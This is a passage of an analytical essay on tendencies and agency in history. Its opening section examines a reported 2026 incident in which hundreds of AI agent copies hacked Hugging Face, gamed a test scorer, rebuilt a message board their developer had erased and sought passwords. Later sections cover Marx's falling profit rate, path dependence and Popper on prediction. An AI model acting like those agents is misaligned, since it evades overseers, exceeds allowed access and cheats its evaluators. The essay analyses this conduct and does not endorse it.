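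One of the seven models tested caused nearly all the trouble. This suggests that the tendency isn't a fixed feature of AI systems, though milder forms of it are widespread. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes 44 incidents, collected by METR by May 2026, in which agents from several large developers acted against their users' intentions. The Next Web reports that every leading model the British institute tested for cheating did cheat.

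### The model, the copy or the group

In the sentence "The AI broke into Hugging Face", it is unclear what "the AI" refers to. A model is a file, and a developer can run thousands of copies of it at once, each with its own task, text and budget. About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of one research model that OpenAI never meant to release. So "the AI" could mean that model, each of the 700 copies, or the group they formed.

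There is a good case that the copies had tendencies of their own. Each had its own task to pass, and some put that ahead of helping the others. One copy suggested that agents should leave a device behind when they finished, so that the others could learn how the scorer behaved. When its own turn came, it estimated the risk to its score, decided that the others already knew enough, and deleted the device minutes before the end.

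Other agents volunteered for experiments that would almost certainly make them fail their own tasks. Recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left. One volunteer hesitated because it still had a very large budget and stopping early would throw away its chance of success. Then it wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Many volunteers had little to lose, because they had already seen the hidden text and thought the scorer would fail them for it. Even so, it is natural to describe this as a group sacrificing its members. In Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), the METR researcher David Rein calls the result "a complex mini-society of AIs".

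The group did have some of the procedures that List and Pettit ask for. Agents owned particular jobs, could put a job on hold and could veto a plan. One proposed emailing a real researcher to ask for access to data, and asked the others for consent. Another vetoed the email as manipulation, and the first obeyed. At other times the procedures hardly worked. One agent allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky step, heard none and went ahead. In the early hours of 12 July a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, for reasons the investigators couldn't establish. All eleven main coordinators were gone by then. Unlike a ministry that loses its senior staff, the group didn't appoint replacements, and the attack soon faded.

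The model is the least visible of the three, but only the model explains why the agents' message board came back. OpenAI erased an earlier board on 6 July, and two days later new copies of the agents had built another. The tendency evidently survived in the model, and OpenAI traces it to training that rewarded agents for cooperating through an official tool. Some of what looks like conspiracy may also be copies of the same model arriving at the same idea separately. Two copies invented personal mailboxes about five hours apart, the second apparently without any information about the first.

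This makes it harder to say whether the incident confirms instrumental convergence. The theory fits well with the finding that 66 of the 100 agents showed a broad interest in getting passwords or shared equipment, often with only a vague idea of their use. But it also predicts that agents will try to stay in operation, and some copies chose to end their own runs. If the agent is the copy, the prediction failed in those cases. If it is the group, the agent lost little and might have learned a lot. If it is the model, the agent lost nothing, because ending a run leaves the model's file unchanged. Anyone who predicts that an AI will resist being switched off therefore has to say whether they mean the copy, the group or the model.

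The choice between the model, the copy and the group can depend on the purpose. The inclination to probe and cooperate was in the model, the copies made the particular plans, and the division of labour belonged to the group. The three also call for different remedies. Stopping a run deals with one copy and erasing the board breaks up the group, but the inclination remains until somebody retrains the model or stops using it.

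### The case for a social technology

The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans make the most thorough argument that such systems are not agents. In *Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies* (2025), they compare large models with writing, libraries, markets and bureaucracies, and think it is a category error to see the models as agents in the making. Farrell and Shalizi developed the argument further in May 2026.

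Farrell and Shalizi start from the fact that no person or organisation can deal with the world in full detail. In nineteenth-century Chicago, grain traders sorted wheat into a few grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. A grade is what they call a coarse-graining, a summary that keeps some features of a thing and drops the rest. Prices and the entries in Scott's forest ledger are also coarse-grainings. Such summaries let millions of strangers cooperate, but they leave out details that matter, and some people profit from the omissions. The owners of Chicago's grain elevators mixed just enough good wheat into poor wheat for the mixture to qualify for a higher grade, at the farmers' expense.

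Farrell and Shalizi regard a language model as a summary of an enormous body of human writing. On their view, someone who asks it for advice about a lease is dealing with the many people who have written about leases, though it seems to her that she is talking to a machine. People have long made the same mistake about markets and nations, treating them as if they had intentions. Farrell and Shalizi also deny that a language model is an optimiser, since it is only the result of developers optimising its parameters during training. They cite research by Hägele and colleagues (2026) suggesting that models become less coherent the longer they reason, which one would not expect of a system that relentlessly pursues goals.

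Part of this view fits the events of July well. OpenAI had told the agents to pass a test, so they didn't choose their goal, and nothing in the incident shows that they were self-motivated. Their holds, vetoes, mailboxes and talk of sacrifice plausibly come from the human writing they had learned from. They were also often confused, spending days evading an imaginary scorer and claiming to see patterns in random crashes. OpenAI's finding about the harness also fits this view, because it shows how much depends on the arrangements people put around a model.

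However, the comparison with the grain trade supports the view that AI systems have tendencies of their own. The score in OpenAI's test was also a coarse-graining, because it recorded whether an agent had the hidden text but not how it got it. The agents looked for ways to exploit what the score left out, which a library doesn't do even if its books describe how. They were like the elevator owners, who acted on the grades, rather than the grades themselves.

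Classing AI with bureaucracies doesn't settle the question either. A firm or a ministry can pass several tests of agency, so a system that resembles one may pass them too. The agents may have been incoherent in many ways, but hundreds of them kept pursuing one aim for days despite repeated failures. Farrell and Shalizi's claim is easier to defend if it is about the model as a file or as something that answers questions, but much harder once a harness lets the model act for days.

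### Whether people are really afraid of capital

A different reply is that people who fear AI have mistaken what they are afraid of. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made this argument in a 2017 essay, *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. Elon Musk had imagined an AI that was told to pick strawberries and ended up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang thought technologists found this believable because their own companies already pursued growth at any cost.

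The Marxist version treats the mistake as another case of commodity fetishism, Marx's idea that Lukács developed into reification. Matteo Pasquinelli, in *The Eye of the Master* (2023), argues that AI imitates the way people organise labour rather than the way a brain works. On this view, the break-in is an ordinary result of setting targets. In 2016 American regulators fined the bank Wells Fargo because its staff, under pressure to meet sales quotas, had opened up to two million accounts that customers may never have asked for. The quotas were enough to explain what the staff did, and a Marxist would say that talk of rogue agents draws attention away from the firm that set the target and switched off the safeguards.

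The reading explains a good deal about the circumstances but less about what the agents did in them. Competition gives developers a reason to value models that never give up, and to run tens of thousands of agents before anyone has checked all the tasks. But the British institute, which doesn't sell AI and had no profit to make from its test, found similar behaviour, although in models that companies had trained. A publicly owned laboratory that rewarded its models for passing tests would also have to worry about problems like the forgotten folder.

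The reasoning also has a gap, because the fear of AI could be justified even if people learned it from their experience of companies. A child who fears a strange dog because another dog once bit her may still be right to fear this one. The comparison with Wells Fargo supports both sides, because the bank's staff were agents who found their own ways to meet someone else's goal.

### How the three candidates do on the tests

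| Test | The model as a file | One running copy | The group of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better predictions | Not until somebody runs it | Yes | Sometimes |
| Consistent judgements | No | Partly | Partly, through holds and vetoes |
| Adapts as a unit | Only if people retrain it | Yes, within a run | Yes, for a few days |
| Maintains itself | No | Hardly | Briefly, on borrowed equipment |

A running copy of an AI model best fits the description of an agent. Its behaviour can be predicted from its goals and beliefs, even where the beliefs are false, and it changes its approach when something fails. Kenton and colleagues would want an experiment before calling it an agent. The July records don't come from an experiment, but they include something close to one. One leading coordinator hoped that Hugging Face's servers were connected to its own task and sent others to look for the connection.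 They found none, and the coordinator appears to have lost interest, though it may just have run out of budget. The group adapted faster than many states do. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face and another confirmed it, hundreds dropped their other work and joined in.

None of the candidates qualifies as a subject in Hegel's sense. The agents did maintain some continuity by backing up their notes, and the copy that founded the message board passed its research on to a successor with the same task and a larger budget. Later agents found the board and adopted its customs. But the group produced none of the computing power it ran on, and it couldn't have lasted long if OpenAI had stopped supplying it. OpenAI could therefore have ended the attack at any time once it knew about it, but it didn't link its own agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had shut them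 out.

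## How actual history departs from a tendency

The simplest reason a system's history departs from its tendency is that another cause counteracts it. For example, OpenAI's models attempt far fewer break-ins when they run under ChatGPT's standing instructions, though they may still be inclined to attempt them. History can also surprise people when nothing counteracts a tendency, because their separate actions may add up to something none of them intended, or an early accident may determine which of several possible outcomes occurs.

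One of the longest-running arguments about counteracting causes is over Marx's claim that the rate of profit tends to fall.

### Why Marx expected profits to fall

Marx divides what an owner spends into constant capital (c), which pays for machinery and materials, and variable capital (v), which pays wages. In his theory only labour adds new value, and what workers add beyond their wages is surplus value (s), the source of profit. The rate of profit compares it with everything the owner has spent:

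rate of profit = s ÷ (c + v)

In *Capital Vol. III*, Marx imagines 100 workers who earn £100 a week between them and produce another £100 for their employer. He then raises the amount of machinery and materials they work with:

| c | v | s | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 100 | 66.7% |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 33.3% |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 25% |
| 400 | 100 | 100 | 20% |

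The workers produce the same surplus in every row, but the employer needs more and more capital to obtain it. Marx thought competition would push firms down this table, because each has to match its rivals' machinery.

Total profit can grow while the rate of profit falls. In another of his examples, capital rises from 6 million to 18 million and profit from 2 million to 3 million, so profit grows by 50% while the rate of profit halves. International Viewpoint's *Global profits an upward turn* describes a similar pattern in the United States, where profits have grown faster in the 2020s than in the 1980s although the rate of profit has drifted down.

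Given how much machinery industry had acquired, Marx thought the real puzzle was why the rate hadn't fallen faster. The next chapter of *Capital Vol. III* lists six counteracting influences:

- Employers lengthen the working day or speed up the work, which raises s.
- They push wages below the value of labour-power, roughly what workers normally need to live on.
- Machinery and materials get cheaper, so c rises more slowly than the quantity of them.
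- Unemployed workers are cheap to hire, which encourages new trades that use a lot of labour, such as luxury goods.
- Foreign trade brings in cheaper food and raw materials, and investments in the colonies may earn more than those at home.
- Railways and similar companies pay their investors only modest dividends, so Marx leaves their low returns out of the average.

These influences can be powerful. If machinery and materials halve in price, the rate of profit in the last row of the table rises to 100 ÷ 300, or 33.3%. If the employer also doubles the surplus by working people harder, the rate becomes 200 ÷ 300, or 66.7%, which is where it started.

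Squeezing workers can raise the rate of profit only so far, however. In a normal week the 100 workers add £200 of new value, so even if they worked for nothing, the rate of profit on £400 of machinery and materials could be at most 50%. Machinery has no such limit on how cheap it can get. Marx's law therefore depends on the value of machinery and materials growing faster than the labour that uses them, and *Marxism, Logic and the Rate of Profit* (2020) doubts that this has to happen.

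### Okishio's theorem

In 1961 the Japanese economist Nobuo Okishio proved that, under certain conditions, the machinery owners buy to make more profit can't leave them with a lower rate of profit. Basu (2024) sets out the result in *Technical Change and the Rate of Profit in Classical-Marxian Models*. The proof assumes that firms adopt a new technique only if it cuts their costs at current prices and wages, and that real wages (what workers can buy with their pay) then stay the same. Under these conditions, the rate of profit will be higher than before once the technique has spread and prices have settled.

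A farm can illustrate this. It grows 100 sacks of corn, its only capital is seed corn, and it pays its workers in corn:

| | Old method | New method, same wage | New method, higher wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed (sacks) | 50 | 60 | 60 |
| Workers | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Wage per worker | 3 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Total cost | 80 | 75 | 84 |
| Profit | 20 | 25 | 16 |
| Rate of profit | 25% | 33% | 19% |

At a wage of 3 sacks, the new method is cheaper, so the farm adopts it. The farm now uses more seed and half as many workers, which is the change Marx expected, but the rate of profit rises.

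The last column shows what happens if wages keep pace with productivity. Under the old method, ten workers produced 50 sacks more than the seed they used and received 30 of them, or 60%. Under the new method, five workers produce 40 sacks more than the seed. If they still receive 60%, each gets 4.8 sacks, and the rate of profit drops to 19%. Returning to the old method wouldn't help, because at that wage it would earn only about 2%. The new method's rate of profit falls below the original 25% only if the wage exceeds 4 sacks.

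Basu points out that Marx and Okishio can both be right about the rate of profit, because Marx assumed a fixed division between wages and profits, while Okishio assumed fixed real wages. *Marx after Okishio* (2022) derives conditions under which the rate of profit falls as Marx described in an economy with many goods.

A more radical reply rejects the theorem even if real wages don't change. *The Okishio Theorem* defends critics who think Okishio's proof is wrong to value a firm's purchases and its later sales at the same prices. Suppose corn costs £1 a sack at sowing time, and the new method lowers the price to £0.90 by the harvest. The farm spends £75 and takes in £90, so its rate of profit is 20% in money but 33% in corn. The money figure matters a great deal to a farmer who has borrowed the £75. But it returns to 33% as soon as prices stop falling, so this reply works only if prices keep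 falling for as long as the rate of profit is supposed to stay low.

Basu's reply is more useful for explaining history because it connects the rate of profit to the strength of labour. In his model, new techniques can lower the rate whatever owners expected if wages keep up with productivity, as they did in rich countries until the end of the 1970s. Where labour is weak or plentiful, new techniques can lower the rate only if owners chose them expecting wages to fall.

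### What the estimates show

Basu, Huato and colleagues (2021), in *World Profit Rates, 1960–2019*, estimate that the world rate of profit was about 14 to 15% in the early 1960s and about 12% in the early 1980s. It then recovered a little and drifted down again. They split the rate into two parts:

profit ÷ capital = (profit ÷ output) × (output ÷ capital)

Between 1960 and 1980, output per unit of capital fell by 0.90% a year while the share of output going to profit rose by 0.20% a year, so the rate of profit fell by 0.70% a year. After 1980 it fell by only 0.09% a year, because output per unit of capital fell more slowly and the profit share rose faster. This resembles Marx's account, in which owners use more capital to produce the same output and a rising profit share slows the fall in the rate of profit.

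*Analysing the world rate of profit* (Karambakhsh, 2024) also finds a decline between 1952 and 2019, using data from 32 countries and four definitions of the rate. In *Measuring a world rate of profit again*, the economist Michael Roberts, a long-standing defender of Marx's law, discusses a later article by Karambakhsh. Roberts reports a rate of 11% in 1966 and 7% in 2019, with a partial recovery from 1982 to 1997.

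Other researchers disagree. Trofimov (2017), in *Profit rates in developed capitalist economies*, studied 21 rich countries from the 1960s to the late 2000s and found no common trend. The rate fell in some countries, rose in others, and wandered or kept returning to its average in the rest. *The Return On Private Capital Across Countries* covers 88 countries and finds that the return was roughly constant from 1970 to 1990, then rose sharply up to 2014, especially in poor countries.

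Some of this disagreement comes from what researchers count. Trofimov includes houses and government property in the capital stock, which someone studying private firms might leave out. *Profit Puzzles and the Fall of Public-Firm Profit Rates* (Davis, Sollaci and Traina, 2023) found that the profit rate of listed American firms had fallen since 1980, while the rate for all American firms stayed constant. The starting date also matters. *Long-Term Trends in Profitability* describes a 1987 review that found every American series going back to 1929 was stable or rising, because profitability rose sharply during the Second World War. A series that starts in the 1960s leaves out this rise and begins near the high level that followed.

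### What would count against the law

Roberts argues that the figures confirm Marx's explanation of why the rate of profit moves. It falls when constant capital grows faster, relative to wages, than the rate of exploitation does, and rises when it grows more slowly. But no figures could have shown otherwise. Dividing the top and bottom of Marx's formula by v gives

rate of profit = (s/v) ÷ (c/v + 1)

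and this holds whether the rate falls for a century, rises for a century or goes up and down. To test the law, one would have to predict which part will grow faster, and *Marxism, Logic and the Rate of Profit* complains that the theory comes with no method for doing so.

Claims about tendencies can still be informative. In *A System of Logic* (1843), John Stuart Mill recommended stating every causal law as a tendency, because another cause may always counteract it. Gravity pulls on a rising balloon as well as on a falling stone. But Mill had also argued, in an 1836 essay on the method of political economy, that disturbing causes have laws of their own. If you know how much a balloon weighs and how much air it displaces, you can work out in advance whether it will rise. Appealing to a counteracting cause is therefore a real explanation here, because it could be shown to be wrong.

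The philosopher Nancy Cartwright goes further and treats tendencies, which she calls capacities, as real features of things. Aspirin, one of her examples in *Nature's Capacities and Their Measurement* (1989), has the capacity to relieve headaches even though it doesn't relieve every headache. People learn about a capacity in conditions where little else interferes, as in a careful medical trial, and then rely on it elsewhere. In *The Dappled World* (1999), she warns that such conditions are rare outside laboratories.

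Marx's law does badly by both standards. You can remove the air from around a balloon and watch it drop, but you can't remove the cheapening of machinery to see what the rest would do, because in Marx's account the same rise in productivity that gives each worker more machinery also makes the machinery cheaper. Rising productivity also tends to increase the rate of exploitation, and the Marxist economist Paul Sweezy concluded in 1942 that we can't work out from theory alone which way the rate of profit will go. One might equally say that the rate of profit tends to rise and that costly machinery counteracts this.

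Basu's version is easier to test, because one can measure the strength of labour without looking at profits. It fits the American record, in which the decline reversed in the early 1980s as labour weakened, but Basu knew that record when he built the model. A country where unions recover in the future would provide a better test.

The falling rate of profit is poor evidence that actual history departs from tendencies. Until we know that profits tend to fall, we can't say that a period of high profits departs from that tendency.

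### What no one willed

The second kind of surprise can occur without a counteracting cause. Adam Ferguson made his remark about results of human action but not of human design in *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), while criticising legends about founders. Tradition credited Sparta's constitution to Lycurgus and Rome's to Romulus, but Ferguson thought such institutions grew out of people's circumstances and habits. He repeated a saying attributed to Oliver Cromwell, that a man never climbs higher than when he doesn't know where he is going, and thought it even truer of communities.

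Engels tried to explain how this happens in a letter of September 1890, *Engels to J. Bloch*. He compares people's wills to forces in mechanics. If two people tow a boat from opposite banks of a canal, each pulls towards their own side and the boat moves along the middle. In history, millions of people pull at once, everyone obstructs everyone else, and "what emerges is something that no one willed". Engels adds that this doesn't make anyone's will equal to zero, because each contributes to the result.

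Engels also holds that economic development finally prevails through all the accidents. The boat comparison doesn't support this, because if the boat's course depends on everyone's pull, nothing guarantees that it will end up where the economy was heading. Roso (2024) explains in *Engels after Marx* that Althusser objected to Engels's starting point, since the idea of history as the work of individual wills came from the bourgeois philosophers Marx was trying to leave behind. Roso thinks a metaphor of this kind can describe a new idea but can't replace a theory.

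Unlike forces in mechanics, people decide what to do partly by guessing what others will do, and they can all make the same bad guess. In *Logic and Society* (1978), the philosopher Jon Elster calls the result counterfinality, a word he borrows from Jean-Paul Sartre. He defines it, roughly, as what happens when each person acts on an assumption about the others that can't be true of everyone at once. If one person stands up at a football match, she sees better, but if everyone stands, hardly anyone does.

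Suppose potato farmers, who have to plant months before they sell, all expect last year's price. They plant enough for 1,000 sacks for every £1 of that price, so at £20 a sack they plant enough for 20,000. Buyers will take 10,000 sacks at £20 each, and the price has to drop by £1 for every extra 1,000 sacks.

| Year | Last year's price | Sacks grown | This year's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £20 | 20,000 | £10 |
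| 2 | £10 | 10,000 | £20 |
| 3 | £20 | 20,000 | £10 |
| 4 | £10 | 10,000 | £20 |

Every farmer wants to sell a lot of potatoes when the price is high, but they all sell little when it is high and a lot when it is low. Together they take £200,000 a year. If they grew 15,000 sacks every year, the price would stay at £15 and they would take £225,000. No outsider has blocked their plans, and no single farmer is to blame, since any one of them could have planted more in year 1 without noticeably affecting the price.

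If farmers change their planting half as much as in the table for each £1 change in price, the price goes from £20 to £12.50, then £16.25, and settles near £15. If they react more strongly than in the table, the swings get wider each year. Economists call this the cobweb model, after the pattern it makes on a graph. In the 1920s and 1930s they used it to explain regular cycles in pig prices.

One objection is that farmers would notice the pattern and plant more after a year of low prices. If enough of them did, the cycle would disappear. The economist John Muth argued in 1961 that people who understand a market won't keep making the same mistake.

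But people who understand a tendency can't always stop it. The mill owners who cut wages until nobody can afford their shirts may see exactly what is happening and still need an agreement or a law to stop. The corn farms are in a similar position if wages rise with productivity. Each adopts the new method because it would earn 33% at the current wage, but once they all adopt it, wages rise and they earn 19%. If Marx's law is true, it is probably an unintended result of owners trying to raise their profits.

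### Hegel's cunning of reason

Hegel thought that unintended results, such as Caesar's ending of the Republic, serve a hidden purpose, and he called this the cunning of reason. In his view, people serve that purpose by acting on their passions, and they suffer for it, as Caesar did when he was assassinated.

In his lectures on the philosophy of history, Hegel says that human passions build up a social order that then restrains them. He compares this to building a house. The builder uses fire to melt the iron, wind to fan the fire and water to turn the wheels that cut the wood. The finished house then keeps out the wind and rain, and resists fire.

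The comparison includes a builder who wanted the house and put the wind to use, but history may have no builder. Nobody plays that role in the potato cycle, which serves no identifiable purpose. To show that reason, or capital, had arranged an outcome, one would need to show that the outcome was useful and explain how its usefulness helped bring it about.

Marxists, too, sometimes explain an event by its effects without showing what caused it. Roberts writes that crises are "necessary" to cleanse the system of old capital, because bankruptcies leave the surviving firms with cheaper machinery and better prospects. A slump may well have this effect, but the effect doesn't explain why the slump happened. Owners cause slumps by trying to save their own firms, not by trying to restore the general rate of profit.

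### How an early accident can last

Engels's letter also gives an example of something his comparison with forces doesn't capture, an event that might have gone differently but had consequences for centuries. He says that only a pedant would claim that economic necessity made Brandenburg, of all the small states in northern Germany, a great power. Its rulers had also acquired Prussia, which involved them in Polish affairs and so in international politics.

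Whether an accident has lasting effects depends partly on how the system responds to it. In a simple example, an urn holds one red ball and one white ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and puts it back with another of the same colour. If the first ball is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one white, so the chance of drawing red rises from 1/2 to 2/3. The chance that the first three balls are all red is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4, or 1/4, and if that happens, four of the five balls in the urn are then red.

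The share of red eventually settles, but it may do so anywhere from 0 to 100 percent. The first draw moves it by 17 percentage points, while the thousandth can't move it by more than about a tenth of a point. So somebody who knew the rules perfectly could predict that the share would settle, but not at what value.

The economist W. Brian Arthur used urns like this to study products that become more useful as more people adopt them. In a 1989 article he described people choosing between two technologies, and his argument also applies to two messaging apps, Alpha and Beta. Before either app has users, half the people value Alpha at 10 and Beta at 8, and the other half value Beta at 10 and Alpha at 8. Each existing user adds 0.5 to an app's value. People arrive in random order, and each chooses the app they value more at that moment.

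At first, newcomers follow their tastes. But once Alpha happens to have five more users than Beta, even a newcomer who prefers Beta values Alpha more, at 8 + 2.5 = 10.5 against 10 for Beta, before counting the users both apps share. From then on, everybody picks Alpha. One app is bound to win, but which one depends on chance.

The winner may also be the worse one. Suppose each user would add 1 to Beta's value but only 0.5 to Alpha's. If the first five people happen to prefer Alpha, the sixth will choose it whichever she prefers, and so will everyone after her. Once Alpha has 100 users, it is worth 60 to people who like it, but Beta with 100 users would have been worth 108 to them. Nobody switches, because the first person to switch would have no one to talk to.

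### The keyboard dispute

The best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. The economic historian Paul David argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985) that the layout owes its success to its early start. Christopher Latham Sholes designed it in the 1870s, partly to stop the typewriter's metal bars from jamming. Typists learned the layout that offices already had, which gave offices a reason to keep buying it. August Dvorak patented a rival layout in 1936. Hardly anyone switched to it, although in US Navy experiments cited by David, its extra speed repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days of full-time work.

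Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis disputed this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990). They found the Navy's experiments badly designed and noted that Dvorak had probably run them. They preferred a 1956 government study in which typists who switched to Dvorak's keyboard needed more than 25 days, at four hours a day, to regain their old speed. When both groups then trained further, the typists who had stayed with QWERTY improved more. If QWERTY is about as good as its rival, people have lost little by keeping it.

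This is a serious objection to the claim that markets get stuck with bad products, but a weaker one to path dependence, because QWERTY may still have won by chance over other layouts that were equally good. Typewriters have only one history, and we can't rerun it from the 1870s to find out whether another layout could have won.

### One set of songs, eight histories

Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with music in an experiment they published in *Science* in 2006. The 14,341 participants, most of them from a website for teenagers, visited an online "Music Lab" where they could listen to and rate 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked.

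The researchers randomly assigned visitors to an independent group or to one of eight "worlds". Visitors in the independent group saw only the names of the bands and songs, while those in the worlds also saw how often earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. Every world began with the same songs and no downloads, and because assignment was random, tastes did not differ systematically between worlds. If quality alone decided success, the same songs should have been the most popular in all eight.

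The songs did not rank the same in every world. "Lockdown", by the band 52metro, came 26th of 48 in the independent group, first in one world and 40th in another. The songs that the independent group judged best seldom did very badly, and those it judged worst seldom did very well, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere. According to Watts, a song in the top five for quality had only about a 50% chance of finishing in the top five for success.

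Salganik and colleagues ran the experiment in two forms. In the first, they arranged the songs in a grid in random order, with the download counts beside them. In the second, they listed the songs in order of popularity, which made the counts harder to ignore. The gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider in the second form, and success was on the whole harder to predict.

In a follow-up published in 2008, Salganik and Watts reversed the popularity list, so visitors saw the least popular songs at the top. Many songs then gained or kept the popularity the false list gave them, but the very best ones slowly climbed back. An early intervention can therefore redirect the process, though it works less well against a strong preference.

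The experiment was small, downloads were free and nobody advertised, so it can't show how often history works like this. But it provides something the keyboard dispute lacks, a separate measure of the tendency. The independent group shows which songs people prefer when they can't see one another's choices, much as a medical trial shows what aspirin does when little else interferes. The eight worlds then show how far results depart from those preferences. We have no equivalent of the independent group for Marx's law.

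### Departures from inside and outside

Counteracting causes may come from outside a system or from inside it. Parliament's limits on working hours were an external obstacle to capital, because competition between employers had not produced them. Cheaper machinery is an internal cause, because it comes from the same competition that makes firms mechanise. The spruce forests Scott describes also failed from within, because the first crop used up the soil that the second depended on. Of these examples, only the limits on working hours show that people outside a system can check it.

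Unintended results usually have causes inside the system, and it is easy to confuse a departure from people's plans with a departure from the system's tendency. When potato growers all follow last year's price, the market tends to swing, so the swings depart from the farmers' plans but not from the market's tendency. The same is true of Tilly's kings, whose efforts to raise money for wars led to parliaments. Such cases support the claim that history departs from a tendency only if someone had good reason beforehand to attribute a different tendency to the system.

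Where outcomes are path dependent, a chance event may come from outside the system, but the system's own workings make its effects last. In an app market, who signs up first matters little until the next person copies them. There may be only a tendency to settle on some outcome, with no particular outcome from which history could depart. People therefore have some influence over the result, but much more early on than later.

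AI is the easiest of the three systems to study in this way, because people can run the same model many times from the same starting point. Most runs of the British institute's exercise involved no unsanctioned action, so a single run would probably have missed the problem. The return of the message board at OpenAI suggests that the first one did not arise purely by chance. Researchers studying capital and the state usually have to compare countries instead, and countries differ in far more than the chance events early in their history.

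## How far the course of history can be foreseen

Any forecast based on a tendency needs to say that it holds only if nothing counteracts the tendency. Marx and Engels left out this condition when they called a future communist revolution as well established as the world market. The philosopher Karl Popper tried to prove that nobody could make such a forecast scientifically.

### Popper's argument

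Popper's target was historicism, which he understood as the belief that history follows laws towards a definite end. Most of *The Poverty of Historicism*, published as a book in 1957, argues that historicism is an unfruitful way to do social science. In the preface Popper claims to have gone further and refuted it. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out the refutation in five steps:

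1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism therefore fails, because it aims at something impossible.

Antibiotics illustrate the first two steps. They changed how long people live and how armies fight, but nobody in 1900 could have predicted the discovery that a mould kills bacteria without already knowing that it does, in which case the discovery would have been made in 1900.

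We can sometimes predict that somebody will make a discovery, even though we can't predict what it will be. In 1990 an international group of scientists set out to read the human genome and expected to finish in 2005. They finished in 2003, although none of them could have said in 1990 what the sequence would be.

The third step also needs a restriction, because new knowledge affects some things much more than others. A demographer can forecast fairly well how many 70-year-olds France will have in 2040, since all of them have already been born. Popper accepted this restriction. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes him as saying that the argument rules out predictions only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may influence what is being predicted.

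Popper also accepted conditional predictions. For example, an economist can predict that if a city caps rents far below what tenants would pay, landlords will offer fewer flats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains that he considered such predictions typical of natural science too. Astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally only because the solar system is isolated, stable and repetitive. Human society is none of these, so the success of astronomers is no reason to expect that revolutions can be predicted in the same way.

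Popper thought historicists also confused laws with trends. A law holds wherever its conditions do, but a trend is what has happened so far, and it may stop when the conditions behind it change. If the world rate of profit has fallen since the 1960s, that alone is no reason to expect it to fall until the 2060s. Such a forecast would require explaining the fall and showing that its causes will last.

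Writers disagree about whether any of this damages Marx. An article in Mises Wire mentions the objection that he described tendencies, not inevitable events, and the Stanford Encyclopedia reports a similar defence by the philosopher Richard Hudelson. Both sides can find support in Marx, because he listed counteracting influences for his law of profit but none for his early forecast of revolution. Popper's argument is effective against that forecast, and equally effective against claims that AI is bound to escape human control or that it never will, because either outcome may depend on discoveries nobody has made.

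### What a witness can't see

On 23 May 1618, Protestant nobles in Prague threw two of the emperor's governors and a secretary out of a castle window, and all three survived. Historians often date the start of the Thirty Years War to that day, but nobody in the room could have known that the war was starting.

The American philosopher Arthur Danto used this war to explain what is special about historical knowledge. *What did Danto show?* retells his thought experiment about an Ideal Chronicler, who knows of every event as it happens and records it. The Chronicler's record for 1618 would include the fall from the window and the shouting, but not the sentence "The Thirty Years War begins", because that sentence depends on the events of the next thirty years. Danto (2007), in *Narration and Knowledge*, calls such descriptions narrative sentences.

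Danto's point still allows for prediction, since somebody in 1618 might have guessed that the fighting would last thirty years. But it shows that even perfect information about the present doesn't include which events will turn out to matter. A Lisbon merchant in 1510 could know exactly how much pepper he had without suspecting that Marx would place him near the start of the modern history of capital. Forecasters have the same difficulty when they choose their questions, because the most important question may need a concept that nobody has yet.

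### Predictions that defeat themselves

The sociologist Robert K. Merton asked why deliberate actions so often have results that nobody expected. His 1936 paper, *The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action*, gives five causes, and events described earlier illustrate the first three:

- Ignorance. The Prussian foresters didn't know what the undergrowth did for the soil.
- Error, such as assuming that whatever worked last time will work again. The potato farmers made this mistake about last year's price.
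- Wanting an immediate result so badly that one ignores the others. A king who needs money for this summer's war may not think about what a parliament will demand in twenty years.
- Basic values, which people may follow without considering the results. According to Econlib's *Unintended Consequences*, Merton's example was the Protestant ethic of hard work and self-denial, which made believers rich and so weakened the ethic.
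- Predictions that change what people do. A public forecast can make itself false.

Merton's example of a self-defeating prediction came from Marx, who expected workers to become poorer as wealth became more concentrated. Socialists spread this message, workers organised, and their unions slowed the process he had predicted. McDonough argues that capitalists also read Marx and changed their practices to avoid a revolution. There is some evidence for this, since the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck introduced sickness insurance in 1883 partly to draw workers away from the socialists. But McDonough goes too far in claiming that publication ensured the theory's failure. Unions and social insurance also had other causes, and we can't compare our history with one in which Marx never published.

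A forecast can fail because of discoveries the forecaster couldn't have known about, or because people act on the forecast itself. These two problems are easy to confuse, and predictions of famine show both. In 1798 the economist Thomas Malthus warned that population would outgrow the food supply. McDonough blames the forecast's failure on farming methods that Malthus couldn't have known about, which would have proved him wrong even if he had told nobody. Later warnings of mass starvation did help to defeat themselves, since Econlib credits them with encouraging the research that raised harvests.

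Popper called the influence of a prediction on the predicted event the "Oedipus effect" (Philosophy by the Way, 2019). In the Greek myth, an oracle says that Oedipus will kill his father and marry his mother, and people's attempts to prevent this bring it about. The effect was awkward for Popper because he held that the social and natural sciences share one method, yet a planet doesn't change course when an astronomer publishes its orbit. Popper later pointed out that expectations can affect outcomes in biology too, but *Popper and the Oedipus effect* argues that he never removed the inconsistency.

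### The Fragile Families Challenge

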